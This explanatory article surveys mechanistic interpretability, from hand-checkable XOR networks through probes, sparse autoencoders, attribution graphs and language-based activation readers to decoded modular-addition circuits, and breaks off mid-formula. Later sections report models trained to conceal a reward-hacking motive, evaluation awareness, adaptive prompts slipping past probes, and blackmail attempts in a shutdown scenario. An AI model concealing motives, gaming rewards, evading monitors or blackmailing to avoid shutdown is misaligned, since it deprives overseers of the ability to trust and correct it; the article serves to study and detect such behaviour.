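# Decoding and editing the internal state of neural networks: how far it can go and what depends on it

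## What would it mean to decode and edit a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of them. An automatic training procedure sets these numbers, and nobody can tell what the program will do by looking at them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to change this. Neel Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, defines it as reverse engineering the learned weights into algorithms that a person can follow, much as an engineer might recover source code from a compiled program. Decoding a network means recovering all or part of such an algorithm. Editing a network means changing its weights, or the numbers it produces as it runs, and getting the intended change in behaviour.

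### A network small enough to check by hand

The textbook *Deep Learning*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, works through a complete example in its chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks*. The task is "exclusive or" (XOR): given two inputs, each 0 or 1, answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and otherwise 0. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this, and the best a purely linear model manages is to answer 0.5 every time. So the network has two intermediate units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds a constant (its bias), and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as ReLU. With the textbook's numbers:

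h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The weights and biases here are the numbers that stay the same for every input: the 1s that multiply the inputs, the −1 in the second line, and the 1 and the −2 in the third. The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. The last two columns of the table show what happens after two small changes, discussed below.

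| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ forced to 0 | Output with the −2 changed to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A person can read this network as code: count the inputs that are on, and if both are on, take away two.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville chose those numbers by hand, whereas training starts with small random weights and adjusts them repeatedly. Each round runs the examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. The examples specify what the output should be but not what the units in between should do, which is why those layers are called "hidden". In his talk *Looking Inside Neural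 Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software. Programmers turn a goal into source code and then source code into a binary, while training goes straight from a goal to the parameters, without any source code in between.

Gradient descent, the procedure just described, would usually not find clean whole numbers even for XOR, as the textbook warns. Suppose it found these weights instead: h₁ = max(0, 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂), h₂ = max(0, 1.6x₁ + 1.6x₂ − 1.6), output = 2.5h₁ − 1.25h₂. This is the same program as before with its units rescaled, so it gives the same output on every input, but few readers would recognize it.

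Training could also have found a different program. The network max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) takes the difference between the inputs and drops the sign. It also gets all four cases right, so testing on those inputs can't distinguish it from the counting network. But on the input (0.5, 0.5), which was not used in training, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0. Someone who had read the weights could have predicted both outputs without running either network.

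### Why nobody can simply read the weights

If a network has only four possible inputs, there is little need to read its internals, since one can try every input. But a prompt of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible versions. Olah (2022) argues in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that programmers face the same problem with ordinary software and get around it by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on all its inputs. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does. Olah compares the weights to a compiled binary, the network's architecture to the processor, and the activations to the program's memory.

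An instruction is meaningless without knowing what its variables stand for. This is true of the line "y = x + 5", and also of a weight connecting two activations. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide the memory into variables and work out what each one holds. In a network, the counterpart of a variable is a feature, which is a property of the input or of the network's own processing that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of its activations. In the counting network, h₂ represents the feature "both inputs are on". The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition* and were not fully happy with any. One counts any function of the input, which makes "cat plus car" as much a feature as "cat". Another counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes properties that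 a network represents but humans have not discovered.

Reading would be much easier if each neuron (a single unit, such as h₂) held one feature. Some do, particularly in image classifiers. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere.

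*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how two dimensions can hold three features. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, drawn from the centre of a page at 120° to the other two. The activation vector is the sum of the arrows whose features are present, and a feature's reading is how far that vector extends along its arrow. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference, caused by the overlap between the arrows. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving 1, 0, 0, which are the features' correct strengths.

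The scheme introduces errors when features occur together. With the first two present, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU leaves the correct two features at half their strength. With all three present at equal strength, the arrows cancel to zero, and no method can distinguish this from an input with no features present. Whether the scheme is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, exactly two occur together on about three inputs in ten thousand, and all three on one in a million.

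Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions in which to represent them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with dimension. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over from toy models to real networks. If it does carry over, a researcher studying a language model has to start by finding the directions that represent features, rather than going through the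 model neuron by neuron.

### How researchers test what they find

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a network's activations. Its success shows only that the activations contain the information. In the counting network, h₁ − h₂ equals 1 whenever at least one input is on, so a probe could read "at least one" perfectly, although the network never computes that quantity.

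A circuit is the set of units and connections in a network that carries out one behaviour. In the counting network, the circuit that subtracts 2 when both inputs are on consists of h₂, its incoming weights and bias, and its outgoing weight of −2. The full answer to (1, 1) also needs h₁, which supplies the 2 that this circuit cancels.

Ablation means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes. Setting h₂ to zero leaves three of the four answers unchanged and turns the fourth from 0 into 2, as we would expect if h₂ corrects the case where both inputs are on.

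Researchers steer a network by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, without changing the weights. For example, adding 0.5 to h₂ while the network processes (1, 0) changes the answer from 1 to 0. The effect lasts only while they keep intervening. A change to the weights persists, so replacing the −2 with −1 makes the network compute "or" instead of "exclusive or" on every later run.

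Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches how the network computes its answers. The explanation "it takes the difference between the inputs" fits the counting network's answers in all four cases but is wrong about how the network gets them. Intervention can reveal the error because the two networks fail on different inputs. The counting network gets (1, 1) wrong when h₂ is knocked out, while the difference network gets (1, 0) or (0, 1) wrong when either unit is knocked out.

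### Karnofsky's question

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked what a leading AI company could do if it were about to build AI powerful enough to transform the world and had between six months and two years to make it safe. By default, the company would reward its system for whatever looks good to a supervisor. That may reward the system for deceiving the supervisor, and a system that deceives well is hard to tell from one that behaves well. Karnofsky considered countermeasures including more accurate rewards, deliberate searches for inputs that provoke bad behaviour, tighter security, intensive audits, and AI systems that check one another. He thought the outcome would depend on several questions, including "how tractable will it be to decode and manipulate internal state?"

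He wrote that a big enough success could make up for many other problems, and gave two examples: the ability to reverse-engineer an AI system into clean, editable code, and a training method that uses the system's internals to reliably train out unintended behaviour. A total lack of progress would likely weaken almost every other measure on his list, including having AI systems check one another. By default, he expected something in between.

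He put rough odds on this in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay for general readers. The least ambitious success, "basic mind-reading", would let people find out whether a system is being deceptive or has an aim that nobody intended. He expected at least that much if transformative AI was several decades away, and put the chance at about 50/50 if it was less than a decade away. He thought understanding a system's reasoning in detail, or rewriting it directly, was less likely but definitely possible.

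### Four levels of achievement

A detector for one kind of lie and an annotated listing of half a language model would both count as partial decoding, but their value would differ greatly. It helps to distinguish four levels of achievement, each requiring different evidence: detecting one known property, explaining one behaviour, explaining the whole network, and changing the network predictably.

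To detect a known property, researchers name it in advance and build a probe for it. The probe should work on inputs it wasn't trained on, preferably from a different source. It should also beat a predictor that has no access to the activations, because otherwise it may be picking up something that anyone could read off the text. A failed probe doesn't show that the property is absent, since the usual linear probe can miss information that is there. Shi and colleagues describe two features stored at opposite ends of a single line. The best linear probe accounts for only half the variation in each, however rare the features are, while a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as they grow rarer.

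Explaining one behaviour takes a circuit and interventions on it. Ablating parts of the circuit should destroy the behaviour, ablating other parts should leave it intact, and steering a feature in the circuit should shift the behaviour through the route given in the explanation. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-step scale and reserve the top step for accounts that correctly predict the results of interventions they were not fitted to. They place functional substitution lower, where researchers replace part of a network with a reconstruction and the outputs are preserved. The XOR networks show why, since replacing the whole counting network with the difference network would make no noticeable difference on the four training inputs.

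Explaining the whole network is a far larger claim. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describe the aim as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. The obvious test is to run the specification in place of the network and compare outputs, but the larger the model, the less a good match proves. Bushnaq illustrates this in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* with two OpenAI models. Destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, may make its outputs look quite different, while the much larger GPT-4 might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right after the same damage. A specification can therefore have an excellent average score while missing most of the mechanism, and the missing parts will tend to be those that handle unusual inputs, which matter most for safety. A convincing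 specification would have to cover rare behaviour as well as common behaviour, account for every substantial part of the weights, and survive the same interventions as an explanation of a single circuit.

To make predictable changes, researchers should forecast what an edit will alter and what it will leave alone before making it, then check both on inputs they did not use to choose the edit. For the change from −2 to −1, the forecast was complete, and four inputs were enough to check it. For a language model, it is harder to forecast and check what will stay the same, because the list of things that should has no end. Researchers can reach this level without a full explanation, since a steering direction, like some drugs, can work before anybody knows why.

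Karnofsky's two examples fall at different points on this scale. Turning a network into clean, editable code requires explaining the whole network and being able to change it predictably. Internals-based training could require much less understanding. It needs a detector for the unwanted property and an update rule that uses the detector to remove the behaviour permanently. But the detector has to stay accurate during training, and Karnofsky warned that rewarding safe-looking internal states might produce systems whose internal states merely look safe.

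## What can researchers already read from a model's internals?

A language model breaks its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token it keeps a long vector of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers in each vector, so a prompt of a thousand tokens produces about 60 million numbers. Every method in this section starts from numbers like these, and the methods differ mainly in how much a researcher has to know beforehand. A researcher uses a probe to test for one property chosen in advance, while the newest tools produce a description in English without being given a question.

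### Probes

A linear probe gives each input a score:

score = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b )

Here xⱼ is the activation vector at token j in one layer, usually near the middle of the network, and n is the number of tokens. The probe has one weight in w for each number in the vector, plus a bias b, and σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. To train a probe for, say, requests about malware, researchers collect labelled prompts, run the model on them, store the activations, and adjust w and b by gradient descent, leaving the language model unchanged. The loss is −log(score) for a positive example and −log(1 − score) for a negative one, so it is largest for confident mistakes. Researchers then choose a threshold on a second set of prompts and count errors on a third. They often report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing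 gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Google now runs probes on user-facing versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed them, in which Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. The best probes did about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro to classify the prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the team used the probe for clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

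The main difficulty was that a probe trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. This can happen when the probe averages over tokens, as in the formula above. Suppose each token of a harmful passage contributes 5 and every other token −1. If 50 of a prompt's 100 tokens are harmful, the average is 2. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same 50 give an average of −0.97, and the probe misses them. Kramár and colleagues got better results by taking the highest-scoring token instead of the average. Their changes did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts to get past the probe.

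Deception is harder to detect than malware, partly because researchers have to obtain examples of it. Most of them instruct a model to lie or to argue for a wrong answer. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) used the second method with models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their probes were no better than chance on the smallest models, reached 70–80% accuracy above 7 billion parameters, and exceeded 90% on versions trained to reason at length. By repeatedly removing the direction a probe had found and training another probe, they found about 20 directions in one model and nearly 100 in others. So there does not seem to be a single "deception direction" that is enough to detect deception. Kumar (2026) came to the same conclusion in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. One direction alone gave an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, compared with at least 0.998 for full probes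 on clean data. The full probes failed when the style of the text changed, unless Kumar had trained them on varied styles. With that training, they scored about 0.98 even on styles they had not seen.

A probe can also get a perfect score by detecting the wrong thing. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the honest and deceptive training examples contain identical answers and differ only in the instructions before them. Three of the five probes scored 1.000 on new examples of this kind. On a test set where the instructions also determine what counts as deceptive, the best probe scored 0.992. But on a set of role-playing scenarios, where the deception is in the answer itself, none scored above 0.706. An earlier probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had scored 0.964 on that set with the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so model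 size may explain some of the gap.

A probe with a high AUC can still miss many cases. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on transcripts of AI agents working under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of innocent turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Even 1% means many false alarms, because an agent can take thousands of turns a day. The transcripts came from Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, reading them. GLM had no access to Gemini's internals, so whatever the probe picked up was already in the text. The result is useful for monitoring, but it isn't evidence that anyone can read the internal state of the model doing the deceiving.

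### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to list the features in an activation vector without any labels. An SAE is a small network in two parts. Its encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

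Each column of W_dec is a direction, and together the columns form a dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B, a typical SAE has 73,728 entries, 32 for each dimension of the activation. Training adjusts both parts to minimise this loss, averaged over hundreds of millions of tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the feature strengths.

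The three arrows at 120° from the previous section show why the penalty is needed. They add up to zero, so the activation for "first feature at strength 1" also equals twice the first arrow plus one each of the other two. Both descriptions rebuild the activation perfectly, but the strengths sum to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the first has the lower penalty. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate a feature's strength. If one feature is present at strength 1, the loss for an estimated strength z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest strengths instead.

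After training, a person or another language model reads the passages on which an entry is most active and names the entry. Early SAEs on small models had entries for DNA sequences and legal terminology, and researchers later trained SAEs on models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. But the entries never account for the whole activation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose reconstructions explained about 85% of the variance in a language model's activations. The other 15% is unnamed, and might be noise or features that the dictionary lacks.

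Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also find the underlying features. They built artificial activations from known features, which were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions with about 20 active at a time. They then gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features, with one matching only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common. This is a problem for safety work, where the features of interest may rarely be active.

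Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different check for real models. They trained SAEs with a crucial part kept at or near its random starting values. In one version, the dictionary's directions stayed fixed. In another, the directions could move only slightly, staying within about 37° of where they started. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed fixed. The researchers then scored these SAEs on the standard tests.

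| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well short descriptions predict when entries are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random versions still learned something, since only part of each was frozen, and with tens of thousands of entries, some will match a recognisable topic by luck. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a trained SAE has found something real, though the table doesn't prove that trained SAEs find nothing real.

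Whether or not SAEs find true features, they can be judged by whether they help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on probing, using 113 yes-or-no datasets. For each dataset, they picked up to 128 SAE entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those instead of on the raw activations. There was reason to expect this to work, since a probe that has to use meaningful concepts might be less easily fooled by accidents in the training data. They then added SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods and used a validation set to choose the best method for each dataset. They ended up choosing an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than with the ordinary methods alone. SAE probes also showed no advantage when examples were scarce,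 classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

SAE probes often did worse than plain ones when the test inputs differed from the training inputs, for example when they were in another language or had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. In one dataset, the task was to detect whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". The SAE probe used an entry for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant entry raised the AUC on the altered sentences by 0.024. Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out other uses for SAEs, but a plain probe is the better choice when a researcher already knows what to look for and has labelled examples.

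### Tracing a computation

An SAE lists the features present at one point in the network, but not how they got there. Blocks of neurons between one point and the next mix many features together through ReLU-like steps. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, to predict such a block's output from its input through a sparse list of features. When the transcoder replaces the block, they can easily calculate the direct influence of one feature on a later one by multiplying the earlier feature's strength by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later one reads. An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows running from the prompt, through intermediate features, to the answer. Researchers can also build such graphs from SAE features, using gradients to estimate the influences.

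Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) traced a puzzling case this way in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number, so someone reading the transcript could suspect it of hiding something. The graph showed that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and mostly relied on that. Features for "ends in 91" were active while it was still reading the problem. The tool's output then activated a feature for "ends in 92". Both fed into the final answer, but the earlier result had the stronger influence.

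Many prompts can't be explained this clearly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even their successes captured only a small part of the mechanism. A graph has gaps wherever the dictionary fails to reconstruct the activations. The usual way of building a graph also treats the model's attention to earlier tokens as fixed, so the graph can show what information moved but not why the model attended to those tokens.

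### Putting activations into words

Reading an attribution graph takes training and patience. A more direct approach is to have one language model describe another's activations. LatentQA, from Pan and colleagues, did this by training a model to answer questions about activations. For example, a user might first tell the assistant to include a logical paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply. Researchers store activations from a later part of the conversation and ask how the assistant engages the user. They know the right answer from the earlier instruction, so they can train the model to give it when shown only the activations and the question.

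The weakness is that the wording of a question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering models on this data, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered scores by as much as 10%. The models also confidently made up answers. When asked about a reply concerning electronic locks, one produced an unrelated theory about choosing a memorable brand name. The training data is also limited to properties whose true values researchers know.

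Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, need neither questions nor answers. They start with copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original vector. The score for an explanation z of an activation h is

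reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. An explanation is good, by this measure, if it carries enough information to rebuild the activation. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write high-scoring explanations, while ordinary supervised training improves the reconstructor.

This reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies of the model could in principle develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled as scores rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. They also paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems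 to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after the initial training and 60–80% by the end.

The NLA's explanations contain many invented details. For a prompt about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Another, for a text on Korean history, named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a substantial rate, and more training did not reduce it. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm anything important by other means. For example, they used the attribution graph of the rigged tool to check the NLA's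 earlier suggestion that the model computed 491 in advance.

Researchers tested NLAs by auditing a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to have a known hidden motive. The model was trained on fabricated documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit 47 of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, while concealing the reason. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found the motive behind these behaviors. According to Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the model's training data. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, and SAEs did not reliably help.

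The auditor succeeded several times more often with the NLA, but it still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. The result also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced references to reward-model bias, while one trained two-thirds of the way through produced references to individual habits but not to the motive behind them. The auditor did well without an NLA when it could search the fabricated documents directly.

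NLAs take too much compute to use on everything. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so describing one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. A probe needs only one multiplication per dimension for each activation. It is also hard to tell whether a description reflects what the activation contains or the verbaliser's own inference, because the verbaliser is a large language model with extensive knowledge.

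### The words a model is disposed to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which reads activations with a formula rather than with a second language model. The formula starts by measuring how a small change to the activations at one layer would change the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. Any one Jacobian depends on the prompt, so the researchers averaged over a thousand prompts to get one matrix J_ℓ for each layer ℓ. They then applied the model's normal output step to the result:

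lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here h is an activation vector, norm rescales it, W_U converts it to a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce at some point, though not necessarily immediately. *J-Space*, an independent walk-through of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model.

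When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers moved the part of the activation along the "spider" direction to the "ant" direction. The answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that needed a similar unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

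About 25 of these word directions are active at a time. Together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they have a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part made up of word directions, about 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the word-direction part for another concept's brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder by the same amount.

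The model uses the rest of its internal state, outside the lens directions, for other tasks. When given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, the model names García Márquez. If researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" in the lens directions, it names Victor Hugo. But if the task is just to continue the passage, it continues in fluent Spanish despite the swap. In another test, the model had to continue a text while breaking lines at the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. It managed this with no number appearing in the lens. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the count. The character count was available in both cases, but when breaking lines the model used it without putting it in a form it could report.

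The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory in which the brain broadcasts a small selection of its contents for use in speech and deliberate reasoning, while most processing happens without this broadcast. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences. A list of a model's unspoken words can be accurate and still leave out a computation that determines its behaviour. The researchers accept that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might run this way and never appear in the lens.

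The remaining 90% of the variance may still be describable, and variance measures how much the numbers change rather than how much they matter. The lens has separate directions just for single-token concepts, and the researchers think it captures only part of what they call the "workspace". NLA explanations, which can use whole sentences, allow the reconstructor to recover 60–80% of the variance, although at different layers and by a somewhat different measure. A likely reason is that a reconstructor given "formal Spanish prose, in the middle of a sentence" can infer much of the grammatical information that goes with such text, whether or not the model could report it. The lens is mainly evidence of what a model can say about its own state, which is a separate question from what an outside tool can say about it.

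### How would anyone know that a reading is correct?

Each of these tools reads only certain properties: the one a probe was trained to detect, the entries in a dictionary, the themes that help a reconstructor, or concepts with a one-token name. For most of these properties, researchers have no known correct answers to check the readings against. They can check an NLA's description of the input against the input text, but they have nothing to compare with its description of what the model was computing.

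Reading a model's internals can sometimes help researchers find problems in its training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and they found such examples in the data.

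Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, leaves no such trail. The NLA explanations indicated it on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, although Anthropic says the model never mentioned it in the latter test. The figure for ordinary use of Claude was below 1%. No one can observe what the model believed about its situation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It tended to fall when they made the test prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the activations towards those of a model that has been told it is being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. These results make the measure useful for comparing tests, but they don't show that the true rate on SWE-bench Verified is 26%.

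In another test, an assistant learns that it faces shutdown and that it could blackmail the person responsible. Here the model often did state its suspicion explicitly, and the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than those statements did. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the explanations for tokens right next to an explicit statement of suspicion did not mention it.

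Interventions are another way to check a reading. In a version of the same scenario with Sonnet 4.5, the workspace researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model then said it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and its blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Those directions therefore affected its behaviour. But an intervention can only test a direction that someone has already found, and it doesn't show what else the model represented at the time.

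Models with a planted secret, like the one in the audit, are the closest thing the field has to a way to check a tool's reading against a known motive. They have the same weakness as instructed lies. Researchers implanted the audited model's motive with documents that described it in plain English, which may have made it unusually easy to put back into words. A motive that arose by itself in training might be stored differently, and nobody has a confirmed example to test the tools on.

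## Has any neural network been turned into readable code?

Yes, but researchers have only done this for very small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic, sorting and matching brackets. These tasks have exact rules, so researchers can check the code against the right answer. The first examples took a lot of manual work, but newer methods extract some programs automatically.

### Addition as rotation

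In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network had one layer, with four attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 weights in total. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it answered nearly all the others correctly.

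The network turns addition into rotation. Its first weights convert a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number, the frequency. The attention heads and neurons then multiply the coordinates of the two inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last weights give every possible answer c a score:

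cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at a whole number of turns, so the c that equals a + b modulo 113 gets the highest score.

The sum is easy to do by hand for modulus 5, with k = 1, a = 3 and b = 4. Each step around the circle is 72°. The number 3 is at 216°, with coordinates (−0.809, −0.588), and 4 is at 288°, with coordinates (0.309, −0.951). The first formula gives −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809, and the second gives −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588 after rounding. These are the coordinates of the point at 144°, which is where 2 belongs. The scores are:

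| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

With modulus 113, the points are so close together that the best wrong answer at any one frequency scores 0.998. The network gets a wider margin by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For example, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer. The whole program can be written as one line that returns the c with the largest total score.

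This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. To check that it also describes the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network considerably worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. In the neurons, the formula uses ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten halved the loss, and removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from uniform guessing. Finally, they replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, which raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. They did not replace the other 79 neurons, so the account is very nearly complete.

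Nanda and colleagues also used the decoded algorithm to explain a sudden improvement during training. The network memorised its training pairs early on, but its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for thousands of rounds before rising sharply. By tracking the five frequencies, they found that the network had been gradually building the general method while its accuracy on the other pairs barely changed.

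### A second algorithm for the same task

Other networks trained on modular addition don't multiply at all. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used modulus 59 and compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was constant. The standard one learned the algorithm above, which they call the Clock. The other learned what they call the Pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. Its score for an answer c is

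|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

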